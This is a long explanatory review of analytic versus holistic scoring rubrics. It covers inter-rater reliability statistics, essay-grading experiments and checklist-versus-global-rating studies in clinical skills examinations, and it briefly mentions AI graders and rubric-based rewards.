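# Analytic and Holistic Scoring Rubrics in Human Assessment and AI Grading

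## What analytic and holistic rubrics are, and how scoring is judged

A rubric is a written guide for scoring work that has no single right answer, such as an essay, a design project or a medical student's interview with a patient. It is meant to give different raters (the people or models that assign scores) a common basis for their marks. With an analytic rubric, the rater separately rates each criterion (a quality or requirement, such as organization or a correct diagnosis), and the ratings usually go into a total. With a holistic rubric, the rater gives one rating to the whole work. Researchers have compared the two methods since the 1930s, mostly on student essays, and still disagree about which gives more consistent scores and which gives more meaningful ones.

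*A review of rubric use in higher education* (Reddy and Andrade, 2010) lists three parts of a rubric: the criteria, a description of each level of quality, and a strategy for turning judgments into a score. Its example is an analytic rubric for an annotated bibliography in an educational psychology course. The rubric allots 3 points to the research topic, 4 to the references, 7 to the annotations, 7 to the implications for teaching, and 4 to conventions such as spelling and page numbers. Because these weights are fixed, a flawless reference list always earns a little over half as many points as flawless annotations.

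A checklist is an analytic rubric with only yes or no for each criterion. For example, an examiner of clinical skills might tick whether the candidate asked about allergies. Primary-trait scoring is harder to classify. The rater judges only the quality that matters most for a particular task, which for a letter of complaint might be how likely it is to win a refund. This gives a single score, as holistic scoring does, but the score covers only one criterion. Haswell and Elliot (2019), in *Holistic Scoring of Written Discourse To 1985*, place primary-trait scoring on the border with analytic scoring and object to calling all such procedures "holistic". They define holistic scoring strictly, requiring the final score to come from at least two independent readings. Carr (2000), in *A Comparison of the Effects of Analytic and Holistic Rating Scale Types*, follows the more common usage, in which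 a single overall rating is enough.

### One essay, scored twice

Suppose a class of thirteen-year-olds has twenty minutes to argue for or against a later start to the school day. One pupil (invented, like the scores below) hands in this:

> School should start at nine. At eight I am asleep with my eyes open and so is everyone on my bus. Our science teacher says teenagers get tired later at night then adults do, so it isnt lazyness. Also lunch is too short. Some parents leave for work at seven but the libary opens at seven and we could wait their. If we started at nine the first lesson wouldnt be a waste.

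A rater with a four-criterion rubric, each criterion running from 1 to 5, might score it like this:

| Criterion | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 4 | Clear position, a reason from biology, an answer to an objection |
| Organization | 2 | The lunch sentence strays; the point about parents arrives without warning |
| Sentences and wording | 3 | Plain and readable, one vivid phrase |
| Conventions | 2 | Six errors of spelling and punctuation in a short paragraph |
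| **Total** | **11 of 20** | |

A second rater uses a holistic scale, also from 1 to 5. Level 4 is "a clear position with specific support; faults do not get in the reader's way", and level 3 is "a clear position with some support; faults distract the reader". This rater gives the essay a 4, while the analytic ratings average 2.75.

Neither rater has made a mistake. Both may have noticed the same misspellings, but conventions make up a quarter of the analytic total, while the holistic rater was free to treat the misspellings as unimportant. The pupil learns more from the four analytic scores than from the single holistic one, as long as the rater judged each separately rather than letting a general impression influence them all (the halo effect).

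### Three choices inside a rubric

The labels "analytic" and "holistic" describe how many judgments the rater records. Rubric designers separately choose how fine the scale is and, for an analytic rubric, how to combine the judgments into one score. Arguments about the two methods often treat these choices as one.

Holistic scales can be fine or coarse. In a British study of about 1934 that Haswell and Elliot describe, teachers marked essays by general impression on a hundred-point scale, while an American study of 1966 used holistic scores with three levels. A coarse scale hides small differences of opinion, since two teachers who would have written 83 and 86 may both write B. *What We Know About Grading* reports, in its summary of early grading research, that disagreement fell when teachers changed from a 100-point scale to grades. Comparing a three-level holistic scale with a twenty-point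 analytic total therefore mixes the effect of the scoring method with the effect of the number of points.

The rule of combination can matter as much as the ratings. Say the pupil above needs an average of 3 to pass.

- With equal weights the average is 2.75, and the pupil fails.
- If ideas count three times as much as each other criterion, the weighted average is (3 × 4 + 2 + 3 + 2) ÷ 6, or about 3.17, and the pupil passes.
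- If the rule demands at least a 3 on every criterion, the pupil fails, and no brilliance of ideas could change that.

Adding up criterion scores, weighted or not, lets a strength make up for a weakness. A required minimum on a criterion prevents this, and no choice of weights can reproduce it. Defenders of holistic scoring emphasize this point because an experienced rater can apply such conditions without writing them down, although nobody else can then see what the conditions were.

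Markers can also record analytic judgments and still decide the mark holistically. *Modeling Holistic Marks With Analytic Rubrics* (2019) describes a British university department where markers filled in a grid of criteria for each examination essay and then chose a percentage by overall judgment. The researchers used random forests, which pool the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate how closely each criterion was associated with the final mark across 3,436 of these marks. The resulting order of importance differed from the one the teaching staff had expected. This is some evidence that raters do not know very well how they weight the criteria. However, the same markers produced both the grid and the mark, and a marker who has already decided on a mark may fill in the grid to match.

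Some scoring schemes are hard to classify as either analytic or holistic. In a 1960 study by C. C. Anderson, three markers used a seven-point scale with fixed shares for quality of thought, style and sentence structure. Haswell and Elliot note that researchers have disagreed ever since about which label applies.

### Agreement between raters

Inter-rater reliability is how consistently different raters give the same work the same score or rank. Intra-rater reliability is how consistently one rater scores the same work on different occasions, which can be affected by tiredness, a bad mood, or knowing whose paper it is. Agreeing on scores is different from agreeing on ranks, and the usual statistics measure one or the other.

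Percent agreement is the simplest: the share of papers to which two raters gave the identical score. Its weakness is luck. If two raters each pass 80 percent of papers at random, they will agree on 68 percent of them (0.8 × 0.8 both pass, plus 0.2 × 0.2 both fail). Cohen's kappa removes that share:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Raters with those pass rates who agree on 76 percent of papers have a kappa of 0.08 ÷ 0.32, or 0.25, so their agreement is much weaker than 76 percent suggests. Ordinary kappa treats a one-point disagreement the same as a five-point one. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, and in its quadratic form the penalty grows with the square of the difference between the two scores.

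Pearson's correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the papers. Researchers compute it in more than one way. The version for absolute agreement counts a difference in rater severity, meaning one rater's tendency to score lower or higher than another on the same work, as error:

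ICC = variance between papers ÷ (variance between papers + variance between raters + leftover variance)

The version for consistency leaves the middle term out of the denominator.

Five invented pairs of scores on a ten-point scale make the difference plain.

| Essay | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 |
| 5 | 9 | 7 |

Rater B is always exactly two points harsher. The statistics for these ten numbers are:

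| Statistic | Value |
|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.14 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.50 |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | 0.56 |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency | 1.00 |
| Pearson's correlation | 1.00 |

The two raters' scores correlate perfectly but never match. This does no harm if both raters read every essay and the school wants only a ranking. But if the pass mark is 6, rater A passes four of the writers and rater B passes two, so a pupil whose essay is read by only one rater could pass or fail depending on which rater it is.

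Specialists have confused correlation with agreement. Carr repeats a claim by the writing researcher Liz Hamp-Lyons that a reliability of .70 between raters means they agree only 49 percent of the time. The 49 percent is .70 squared, which is the share of the variance in one rater's scores that a straight-line prediction from the other's scores would account for. It has no fixed relation to how often the scores match. In the table above, the squared correlation is 100 percent, but the raters never give the same score.

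Correlations and intraclass correlations also rise when the essays differ more in quality. The same two raters will look more reliable on a mixed batch than on essays from one strong class, so coefficients from different studies are not directly comparable.

### Construct and validity

Even perfect agreement between raters would not show what their scores measure. The construct is the ability or quality that a score is supposed to measure, and validity is how far the evidence supports the intended interpretation and use of the score.

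Moskal and Leydens (2000), in *Scoring Rubric Development*, give a mathematics task as an example. Dena lists 3.41, 3.42 and so on up to 3.49 and says those are all the numbers between 3.4 and 3.5, but Nakisha says there are more. Pupils must say who is right and explain why. A teacher who gives points for spelling and sentence structure in the explanation will get scores that partly measure grammar, and will read them as scores for mathematics. Clear rules for counting spelling errors might make these scores very reliable, but they would still be wrong for the purpose of assessing mathematics.

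Moskal and Leydens use an older division of validity evidence into three types (content, construct and criterion-related) and add consequential evidence as a fourth. Content evidence concerns whether the criteria cover everything the task is about and nothing unrelated to it. Construct evidence concerns the pupil's thinking. Half of the pupils who guess will write "Nakisha", so a rubric for reasoning needs a criterion for the explanation as well as for the answer. Criterion-related evidence links the scores to some other performance, present or future ("criterion" here means an outside measure, not a line in a rubric). Consequential evidence comes from what happens when people use the scores. If boys score lower than girls, for instance, the teacher has to ask whether the task demanded something unrelated to its purpose.

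Scoring with a rubric is also judged by whether raters consider the listed qualities as they read, and whether scores on different criteria vary independently, because four ratings that always rise and fall together carry little more information than one.

People in the field have not always distinguished reliability from validity. In 1949 Stephen Wiseman, a chief examiner in the English county of Devon, defended general-impression marking partly because he thought a marker's consistency with a standard beyond any one individual was arguably a measure of validity too. In the same article he wrote that a proper validity study would have to follow the children into grammar school and see how they did. Such a study is far harder to run than a consistency check, and researchers have mostly preferred to check consistency. According to Carr, a 1990 review by Brian Huot found that work on holistic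 scoring had concentrated on reliability and at times equated it with validity.

### Where the two methods came from

Concern about marking predates the terms "analytic" and "holistic". In 1912 Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott published the marks that teachers at 142 American high schools had given to copies of the same two English papers. Marks for a single paper differed by as much as 35 or 40 points out of 100. One paper's own teacher had passed it, but 22 of the other teachers failed it. Starch and Elliott expected marks in mathematics to vary less, but their 1913 study found that they varied even more. According to Meadows and Billington's review of this history, one explanation Starch and Elliott gave was that some teachers took marks off for untidy work and others did not.

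A century later Brimi (2011), in *Reliability of Grading High School Work in English*, repeated the exercise in one school district whose teachers had trained on an analytic scheme of writing traits. The 73 who marked on a 100-point scale gave the same student paper anything from 50 to 96. This is weaker evidence against analytic rubrics than it seems, because each teacher was meant to choose how many points each trait was worth, so they shared criteria but no rule for combining them. The student also argued that abortion should be illegal, which may have affected the marks. Still, the result suggests that a shared list of traits is not enough to bring marks together.

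In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) studied why readers disagree. They gave 300 papers by college freshmen to 53 readers, including English teachers, natural scientists, lawyers and business executives, and deliberately supplied no common standard. Ninety-four percent of the papers received at least seven of the nine possible grades. The median correlation between two readers was .31, but this figure describes uncontrolled grading and is not a benchmark for trained raters. The researchers then used factor analysis, which reduces a table of correlations to a few underlying dimensions, and found five "schools of thought" among the readers, which they named ideas, form, flavor, mechanics and wording.

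Supporters of analytic scoring and supporters of holistic scoring can both cite this study. Diederich built an analytic scale on the five factors, and it became very popular with teachers. Haswell and Elliot point instead to an appendix showing that the factors correlate in a way that a single general factor explains, which they take as statistical support for one holistic score. Diederich and colleagues' abstract supports both readings because it reports a substantial core of agreement on general merit along with the systematic differences.

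Holistic scoring gained acceptance in large American tests through the pooling of many quick judgments. For a 1966 study of the College Board's English Composition Test, Fred Godshalk, Frances Swineford and William Coffman collected five essays from each student and had five readers score each essay on a three-level scale. They found that rapid holistic scoring was reliable and added information to the multiple-choice sections. But each student's total combined twenty-five readings and could range from 25 to 75. The study is therefore good evidence for pooled holistic scores, but much weaker evidence for a single score that one teacher gives one essay.

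The rater may now be an AI grader, a language model that scores text written by a student or another model. Developers can also use rubric scores to train a model, adjusting it so that its answers score higher. A score used this way is called a rubric-based reward.

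## Studies that compare agreement between raters under the two methods

Researchers can test which method gives more consistent scores by having two similar groups of raters score the same work, one analytically and the other holistically, and comparing how well the raters within each group agree. Only a few studies come close to this design, and "analytic" does not mean the same thing in all of them.

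### Grading a semester's work piece by piece

Jönsson and Balan (2018), in *Analytic or Holistic*, randomly assigned 24 teachers in Sweden to analytic or holistic grading. All the teachers gave final grades to the same four twelve-year-old pupils learning English, each of whom had written four short texts. The 11 teachers in the holistic group received all sixteen texts at once and gave only final grades. The 13 in the analytic group received the texts in four batches over a semester, graded each text as it came, and used those grades when deciding the final ones.

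| Average over pairs of teachers | Analytic group | Holistic group |
|---|---|---|
| Same grade | 66% | 46% |
| Same grade or one apart | 94% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | .60 | .41 |
| Correlation between rank orders | .97 | .94 |

Raters in the analytic group agreed on the exact grade much more often. In this experiment, however, "analytic" meant grading each assignment separately, and raters did not have to score grammar or organization separately. The result is therefore some evidence about grading a semester's work in pieces, but very little about scoring one essay by separate criteria.

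The percentages also make the evidence look stronger than it is. There were only four pupils, and an average pair of teachers gave the same grade to about 2.6 of them in the analytic group and 1.8 in the holistic group. The analytic teachers had read and graded every text before the final session, so they may have agreed more because they knew the work better. The paper also reports 91 pairs of teachers in the analytic group, but 13 teachers make only 78 pairs (14 would make 91).

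In their written reasons, both groups of teachers mentioned mostly the same qualities about equally often, though the holistic group wrote more about organization. Jönsson and Balan suggest that teachers may see the same strengths and weaknesses but weight them differently. The rank correlations fit this, since nearly all the teachers put the pupils in the same order but disagreed about which grade each place deserved. Grading every assignment may improve agreement because a teacher who has already written down C, C, B and C has little freedom in choosing the final grade.

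Jönsson, Balan and Hartell (2021), in *Analytic or holistic*, repeated the comparison with more teachers and added mathematics. The analytic groups again agreed more, and the effect was clearer in English than in mathematics. This time the groups also gave different kinds of reasons for their grades. Teachers in the holistic groups referred more to the criteria, while those in the analytic groups often cited only grade levels. Some of the extra agreement may therefore come from teachers combining letter grades in similar ways, rather than from judging the work more similarly.

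### Scoring one essay criterion by criterion

Çetin (2011), in *Reliability of Raters for Writing Assessment*, used "analytic" in its usual sense and got the opposite result, with holistic raters agreeing more than analytic ones. The raters were 31 mostly novice teachers of English in Istanbul, all untrained in scoring essays. Some rated eight criteria from 1 to 3 and added up the ratings. The others gave one overall mark out of 24 without a written rubric. The rank correlation was .78 between two holistic raters, .68 between two analytic raters, and .60 when one rater of each kind read the same essay.

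The gap between the correlations of .78 for holistic pairs and .68 for analytic pairs could easily be chance, because each comes from a different, small batch of essays (64 holistic and 138 analytic). The holistic marks were also somewhat more spread out, which raises a correlation, so the gap doesn't show that novices do better without a rubric. The low correlation for mixed pairs is more useful in practice, as a warning that a school that has two teachers mark each essay should at least have them use the same method.

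Schipolowski and Böhme (2016), in *Assessment of writing ability in secondary education*, ran a much larger comparison. They had 1,365 German eighth-graders write short informative and persuasive texts, such as a reply to an elderly woman's letter to a newspaper about rude teenagers on the bus. One group of seven raters scored the texts on a five-level holistic scale illustrated with sample texts. Another group of seven used a checklist of 14 criteria, including punctuation, text structure and the most important arguments. Training took about 80 hours for each system. For every task, two raters from the same group independently scored 180 to 210 of the texts.

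| Type of score | Exact agreement | Reliability between raters |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic, five levels | 57% | .69 |
| One yes-or-no criterion | 83% | .46 |
| Sum of the 14 criteria | not given | .73 |

The figures are medians. Reliability in the table is the intraclass correlation, except for the single criteria, where it is Cohen's kappa. Schipolowski and Böhme treat the two statistics as comparable for yes-or-no data.

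Which method shows higher agreement in this study depends on the statistic. Exact agreement was 83 percent for the single criteria and 57 percent for the holistic scale, but after correcting for chance agreement, the single criteria did considerably worse than the holistic scale. Vocabulary scores were so unreliable on every task that the researchers dropped them from their later analyses.

Scoring by criterion is not necessarily less reliable. The raters in the holistic group also scored content, style and language correctness on separate four-level scales, going through all the texts again for each scale. Schipolowski and Böhme call these scales "semi-holistic", but together they form an ordinary analytic rubric. Their reliabilities were .71, .62 and .66, close to the .69 for the overall rating. So the less reliable scores came from narrow yes-or-no questions, and broader ratings of single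 qualities were reasonably reliable.

Reasonable agreement on holistic scores can also hide disagreement between raters. Harsch and Martin (2013), in *Comparing Holistic and Analytic Scoring Methods*, had raters judge the individual statements in a rating scale as well as give broader scores, and found that raters could agree on a score while interpreting the statements behind it differently.

### Why a total can look more reliable than its parts

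In the German study, 14 shaky criterion scores added up to a total slightly more reliable than the holistic score. This is mostly arithmetic. When a rater makes several judgments, some errors are too generous and others too harsh, and they partly cancel in the sum. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* equivalent ratings, each with reliability *r*, when their errors are independent:

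reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The average of four ratings with a reliability of .50 each has a reliability of 4 × .50 ÷ (1 + 3 × .50), or .80, although the individual ratings are no more reliable than before. At a reliability of .50, half the variance in a rating is error. Averaging four ratings cuts the error variance to a quarter, from .50 to .125, and leaves the true variance at .50, so the reliability is .50 ÷ (.50 + .125), or .80.

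The catch is the assumption of independent errors. A rater who is strict by temperament, or who takes against the essay in its first line, may mark all four criteria down together, and averaging does nothing to remove an error that all four ratings share. Suppose again that each rating is half error:

| Share of the error common to all four criteria | Reliability of the average |
|---|---|
| None | .80 |
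| A quarter | .70 |
| Half | .62 |
| All | .50 |

For the German data, the formula predicts a reliability of .92 for the sum of the 14 criteria if they are equivalent, each has a reliability of .46, and their errors are independent. The actual reliability was .73. One likely reason for the gap is shared errors, since each rater scored all 14 criteria on a text before moving to the next text. Another is that the criteria are not equivalent. They measure different things, such as spelling and quality of argument, and adding these up raises reliability less than repeating the same measurement.

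Comparing a total of 14 judgments with a single holistic rating is therefore a bit unfair to the holistic method. If a second person also rated each text holistically, and the two raters' errors were independent, the formula would raise the German holistic scale from .69 to about .82, well above the analytic total. The analytic total comes with extra detail, but Schipolowski and Böhme point out that summing the criteria loses the specificity that was supposed to justify having so many of them.

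Extra judgments also take time. In *Analytic Versus Holistic Scoring of Science Performance Tasks*, Klein and colleagues (1998) compared the two methods on hands-on science tasks from pupils in grades 5, 8 and 10. Analytic scoring took much longer, but readers using it agreed more. When the researchers averaged scores over all the questions in a task, however, holistic scores were as reliable as analytic ones. They concluded that adding a second reader was not a cost-effective way to make the task scores more reliable. The second reader in the German example might therefore not be worth the expense on a test that already has many separately scored questions.

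A school may still choose the analytic method for reasons other than agreement. *Alternative approaches to scoring* (Waltman, Kahn and Koency, 1998) compared two ways of scoring six middle-school science tasks. Both were broadly holistic, but they differed in how the researchers laid out the criteria and trained the raters. The raters overwhelmingly preferred the more analytic version as a source of information for improving teaching.

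### Training and experience

The National Writing Project, an American network that trains teachers of writing, reports some of the highest agreement in this literature. Its scorers give each paper a holistic score and six criterion scores, all from 1 to 6. Bang (2013), in *Reliability of National Writing Project's Analytic Writing Continuum Assessment System*, found about 90 percent agreement on more than 9,000 papers that two people had scored, counting scores one point apart as agreement. Two people picking numbers from 1 to 6 at random would land within one point of each other 44 percent of the time, and raters who mostly use the middle of the scale would do so more often.

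Bang also estimated that real differences between papers account for roughly .88 to .91 of the variance in scores averaged over two raters. The way the project selected its papers makes raters look more reliable. It chose papers that were unusually easy to score, on which two raters in earlier scoring sessions had matched or come within a point on at least six of the seven scores. It also chose similar numbers of papers at every level from 1 to 6, which gives a wider spread of quality than an ordinary class would.

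The same people gave both kinds of score, so the study can't show which method works better. It does suggest what a school would have to do to get high agreement with either. Very few teachers grade the way these scorers did. The scorers practised on sample papers until they met a set standard, experienced leaders at each table monitored them, and everyone recalibrated after each long break, including meals.

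Research on university coursework also suggests that agreement depends on the rater. In *Assessor experience, not rubric type, determines grading reliability in biosciences coursework*, Chamberlain, Francis and Herrick (2026) collected scores over four years from pairs of assessors, who used a holistic guide for 212 essays and an analytic one for 62. The assessors gave every essay both a holistic and an analytic score, whichever guide they used. The two scores did not differ significantly, and experienced assessors agreed more with the final grade than less experienced ones.

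This design cannot fully support the claim in the title. An assessor who has just given an essay 65 overall is unlikely to give it 50 by criteria a minute later, so the similarity between the two scores is weak evidence of how separate groups of raters would score. Agreement with the final grade is also a questionable measure of reliability. If the two assessors settled that grade between them, the more experienced one may have had more influence on it, and would then agree with it for that reason alone. Experience is still a plausible cause of better agreement, but the researchers could not assign it at random.

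Experience does not always ensure agreement. In Sollerman's *How Raters Differ*, six experienced teachers used shared rubrics to rate 74 Swedish students on oral mathematics tests. Exact agreement was low, and the teachers often differed systematically. Lapses of attention would produce scattered disagreements, so the systematic differences suggest that some teachers were applying different standards under the same rubric.

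### Untrained raters with and without a rubric

Rezaei and Lovorn (2010), in *Reliability and validity of rubrics for assessment through writing*, tested whether a rubric helps raters who have not been taught to use it. Their participants were more than 300 education and business students, many of them practising teachers. Each read one of two essays on economic globalization that the researchers had written. One essay was fluent but did not properly answer the question, while the other answered it fully but contained 20 deliberate errors of language and structure. The participants marked their essay out of 100, first without a rubric and then with an analytic one that gave only 10 points to mechanics such as spelling and grammar.

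Marks varied more with the rubric than without it, although the researchers had expected the rubric to bring them closer together. The standard deviation (the typical distance of a mark from the average) in the four groups was between 10 and 13 points without the rubric and between 14 and 15 with it. Education students using the rubric gave the fluent essay an average of 68 and the correct one about 58. Raters also gave the fluent essay an average of 8.7 points out of 15 for citing sources, although it cited none. At least one rater awarded 22 points on this 15-point criterion, so it is doubtful that everyone was reading the rubric.

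Everyone in a group marked the same essay, so all of the spread comes from the raters, and we can check for the shared errors described above. If the five criterion scores for the fluent essay had varied independently, their standard deviations would have given a spread of about 10 points in the total, but the actual spread was 16. Raters who were generous on one criterion tended to be generous on the others, so their differences added up in the total instead of cancelling out.

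The study has three weaknesses as a test of rubrics. Everyone marked without the rubric first, so the study can't separate the effect of the rubric from the effect of marking the same essay a second time. The average mark was also 9 to 14 points lower with the rubric, and some of the wider spread may come from marks moving away from the top of the scale, where there is little room to differ. Each participant marked only one essay, so the study can't show whether the rubric helped raters put different essays in the right order. It is decent evidence that giving an untrained person a rubric does not guarantee agreement, but only weak evidence that rubrics do harm.

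Bang nevertheless cites Rezaei and Lovorn among researchers who found that a rubric improves reliability, though they found nearly the opposite. Her other source for this claim, *The Use of Scoring Rubrics* (2007), supports it better. In this review of 75 studies, Jönsson and Gunilla Svingby concluded that rubrics can make scoring more reliable, especially when the rubrics are analytic, specific to the topic, and accompanied by example answers or rater training. But they also found, as Jönsson and Balan report, that most of the assessments fell short of the usual threshold for acceptable reliability.

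A later review, Brookhart and Chen's *The Quality and Effectiveness of Descriptive Rubrics* (2015), is more optimistic but sets similar conditions. According to Jönsson and Balan's summary, rubrics can yield reliable scores if the criteria and level descriptions are clear and focused and the raters are adequately trained. Neither conclusion isolates the effect of splitting a score into criteria. A team careful enough to write a detailed analytic rubric may well also choose good examples and train its raters, and any of these could explain better agreement.

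### Which differences survive

Trained raters agree only slightly more on total scores under the analytic method. The fairest estimate available here is the German study's difference between .73 for analytic scoring and .69 for holistic scoring, which could easily arise because the analytic total combines 14 judgments and the holistic score is a single judgment. Klein and colleagues found no difference in the reliability of whole-task scores. A school that has money for more marking and wants more consistent totals should probably spend it on a second independent reader rather than a longer list of criteria, at least for a single essay.

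The advantage that Jönsson and Balan found for analytic grading depends on how agreement is measured. It is 20 percentage points when only identical grades count as agreement but 4 points when neighbouring grades also count, and the rank orders were almost the same under both methods. The 20 points matter to a university that admits students by exact grade. However, they are an argument for grading each assignment during the semester, which a teacher can do just as well with a holistic rubric.

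The clearest difference between the methods is in the reliability of individual criteria. Even after 80 hours of training, ratings on single yes-or-no criteria were much less reliable than an overall rating, although the gap appears only after correcting for chance agreement. A comment such as "vocabulary: not reached" on a pupil's feedback sheet is therefore less trustworthy than the total.

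## Checklists and global ratings in clinical skills examinations

Medical educators have compared narrow yes-or-no items with broader judgments dozens of times, usually in an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE). Students rotate through timed stations and do one clinical task at each, such as taking a history from a standardized patient (a person trained to act out the same illness for every candidate) or stitching a wound on a simulator. An examiner at each station fills in a checklist of actions, a global rating scale, or both. *Agreement and reliability of global rating versus checklist scores* (Ibrahim, McCall and colleagues, 2026) describes a Rwandan final examination in which students spent 12 minutes at each of 15 stations. Examiners filled in a checklist worth 20 marks and then chose fail, borderline or pass based on their overall impression.

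Ronald Harden and colleagues proposed the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) in the early 1970s, when doctors were worried about how much clinical examinations depended on the examiner. According to *The objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) the true origins* (2026), John Stokes recommended checklists "to improve reliability" in a 1974 critique.

The OSCE allows an unusually direct comparison of itemized and overall scoring because examiners can apply both methods to the same performance. However, an examiner who fills in both forms may let one influence the other. Many global scales also ask for graded ratings of several broad qualities, such as efficiency and safety, instead of a single judgment, which makes them analytic rubrics with a few broad criteria. Much of this research therefore compares narrow items with broad ones, as the German essay study did, and only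 some of it compares many judgments with one.

### What the pooled studies found

*A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales* (Ilgen, Ma and colleagues, 2015) combined 45 studies of 1,819 trainees in which examiners used both a checklist and a global rating scale to measure the same skill. The trainees worked with equipment such as mannequins, surgical models and virtual reality, so the results apply better to operating than to talking with patients. The checklists averaged 19 items and the global scales six.

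| Reliability | Checklists | Global ratings | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inter-rater | .81 | .78 | Different examiners score the same performance similarly |
| Inter-station | .69 | .80 | Trainees who do well at one station do well at the others |
| Inter-item | .66 | .92 | Trainees who score well on one item score well on the others |

The inter-rater reliability estimates are too close to show which method is more reliable, since their 95 percent confidence intervals mostly overlap (.75 to .85 for checklists and .71 to .83 for global ratings). Both estimates may also be higher than they would be in an ordinary examination, because many of the studies deliberately mixed beginners with advanced trainees, which made the spread of skill unusually wide.

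Inter-station reliability matters to a school that wants to judge general skill from a handful of tasks. Global ratings had higher inter-station reliability than checklists, but nearly all the studies with several stations used the same global scale at every station and a different checklist at each. Some of the extra consistency may come from examiners getting used to one form. Ilgen and colleagues mention an earlier review of OSCEs that found about the same inter-station reliability for checklists as they did, but a lower figure for global ratings than their .80.

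Global ratings and checklists differ most in inter-item reliability, and this difference is the hardest to interpret. A halo effect could make an examiner's ratings very consistent with each other even if the trainee's skills were uneven. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average correlation between items is about .66 for a six-item rating scale with a reliability of .92, and about .09 for a 19-item checklist with a reliability of .66. These estimates are rough because they combine averages from different sets of studies, and the checklist reliability comes from only four studies, with a confidence interval from 0 to .84.

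Some direct evidence suggests that examiners make one judgment and apply it to every item on the form. *A review of instruments for assessing complex vocational competence* (Greatorex, Johnson and Coleman, 2017) describes a study in which examiners rated medical students on ten traits and also gave an overall grade. The rating on any one trait predicted the overall grade with 75 to 80 percent accuracy. However, broad abilities may actually be correlated, and a checklist can have low inter-item reliability because it tests largely unrelated skills that a good doctor needs, such as remembering to ask about allergies and finding a pulse.

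### How closely the two scores match

The pooled correlation between checklist and global scores was .76, from 16 studies that varied a good deal. The scores therefore shared 58 percent of their variance, and unreliability could account for much of the rest. With inter-rater reliabilities of .81 and .78, scores from separate examiners would correlate at only about .80 (the square root of .81 × .78) even if both instruments measured exactly the same skill. The correlation does not establish that they do, because the same examiner completed both forms in 39 of the 45 studies. This probably raised the correlation, and Ilgen and colleagues could not estimate by how much.

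The correlation between checklist scores and global ratings also varies between tasks. Khan and Khan (2025), in *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores*, analyzed scores for 93 fourth-year medical students in Saudi Arabia at 20 stations, where an examiner typically gave both a checklist score and a five-point global rating. The two scores shared between 35 and 87 percent of their variance, equivalent to correlations of about .59 to .93. Khan and Khan attribute the lowest figure to history taking in their abstract, but in their detailed results it comes from a physical examination station. Shared variance at the history-taking stations ranged from 40 to 85 percent, so the type of task explains little of the variation.

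A low correlation between checklist scores and global ratings does not show which of the two is wrong. The data therefore cannot support the recommendation to base pass or fail decisions mainly on the checklist, and use the global rating to help with borderline cases, where the two scores agree poorly.

Adding up station scores hides such disagreements. In the Rwandan examination, total checklist and global scores correlated at .92, but the correlations at single stations were as low as .28. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that global ratings discriminate better between students, because examiners gave six global fails while no student fell below the 64.4 percent pass mark on any checklist. Six fails among 540 station performances is weak evidence, especially as examiners gave all 36 students the top global rating at two stations. The absence of checklist fails is also odd, because one station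 had an average of 76 and a standard deviation of 13.6, and about seven students should have fallen below the pass mark there if the scores were normally distributed.

### Separate examiners and inexperienced ones

Two older studies had different examiners use the two instruments, so one form could not influence the other. Regehr and colleagues (1998) tested 53 surgical residents at eight stations with models of operations. At each station, one surgeon completed a checklist and then a global rating scale, while a second surgeon gave only global ratings. Inter-station reliability was .79 for the checklists, .89 for the global ratings that followed a checklist, and .85 for the global ratings alone. Surgeons evidently could give consistent global ratings without filling in a checklist first.

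Cunnington, Neville and Norman (1996), in *The risks of thoroughness*, came closer to comparing analytic with strictly holistic scoring. Examiners scored 39 medical students with detailed checklists and another 57 with a single global rating per station, at the same eight stations. Reliability between raters and between stations was the same for both methods, although the samples were too small to detect a modest difference. Scores from both methods also correlated about equally well with a multiple-choice test.

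*The Use of Global Rating Scales for OSCEs in Veterinary Medicine* (Read, Bell and colleagues, 2015) contradicts the expectation that inexperienced examiners most need a checklist to tell them what to look for. Six experienced examiners from Calgary and six novices from Edinburgh watched videos of 12 students doing four tasks, such as haltering a cow and suturing skin. All 12 examiners scored every performance, first with a checklist and then with a global scale of six to eight qualities.

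| Reliability of scores | Checklist | Global scale |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced examiners, six per station | .76 | .86 |
| Novice examiners, six per station | .42 | .70 |
| One experienced examiner per station | .51 | .69 |
| One novice examiner per station | .28 | .50 |

These figures come from generalizability theory, which counts inconsistency between examiners and between stations as error. The lower two rows are projections that are closer to practice, since few schools can provide six examiners per station. Read and colleagues also estimated that with one experienced examiner per station, a global scale could reach .74 with five stations, while checklists would remain below .70 even with 12.

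Checklist scores were also higher than global scores. At one station, the experienced examiners gave an average of 91 percent on the checklist and 69 percent on the global scale. A student who fumbles with a halter before getting it on receives the same tick as one who does it smoothly, so a checklist of easy steps barely distinguishes between them.

The study doesn't isolate the benefit of global scoring, because examiners gave the global ratings after going through each performance item by item. Examiners' experience was also tied to their school, and only the Calgary examiners had previous training with checklists. The study is still good evidence that giving novices a checklist isn't enough to produce reliable scores, which fits what Rezaei and Lovorn found when they gave untrained raters an essay rubric.

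Raters using checklists can also agree poorly about trained doctors. In *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, Dankbaar, Stegers-Jager and colleagues (2014) had eight raters score videos of 22 residents who had just finished a two-week emergency course. Inter-rater reliability was .30 for whether checklist actions were correct and .39 for whether they were timely, compared with .50 for a global performance scale. However, global ratings of communication reached only .27. These figures are far below Ilgen and colleagues' averages, perhaps partly because residents fresh from the same course differ less than a mix of beginners and specialists.

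### Whether experts lose points

A more serious objection to checklists is that they may give less skilled candidates higher scores than more skilled ones. Suppose a station has a 20-item checklist for a patient with chest pain. A student asks all 20 questions and gets full marks. An experienced physician hears that the pain comes on when climbing stairs and stops with rest, asks seven well-chosen questions, reaches the diagnosis and scores 7. Experts can skip questions that earlier answers have made irrelevant, but the examiner can only tick the ones they ask. A global rating would let the examiner give credit for the shorter interview.

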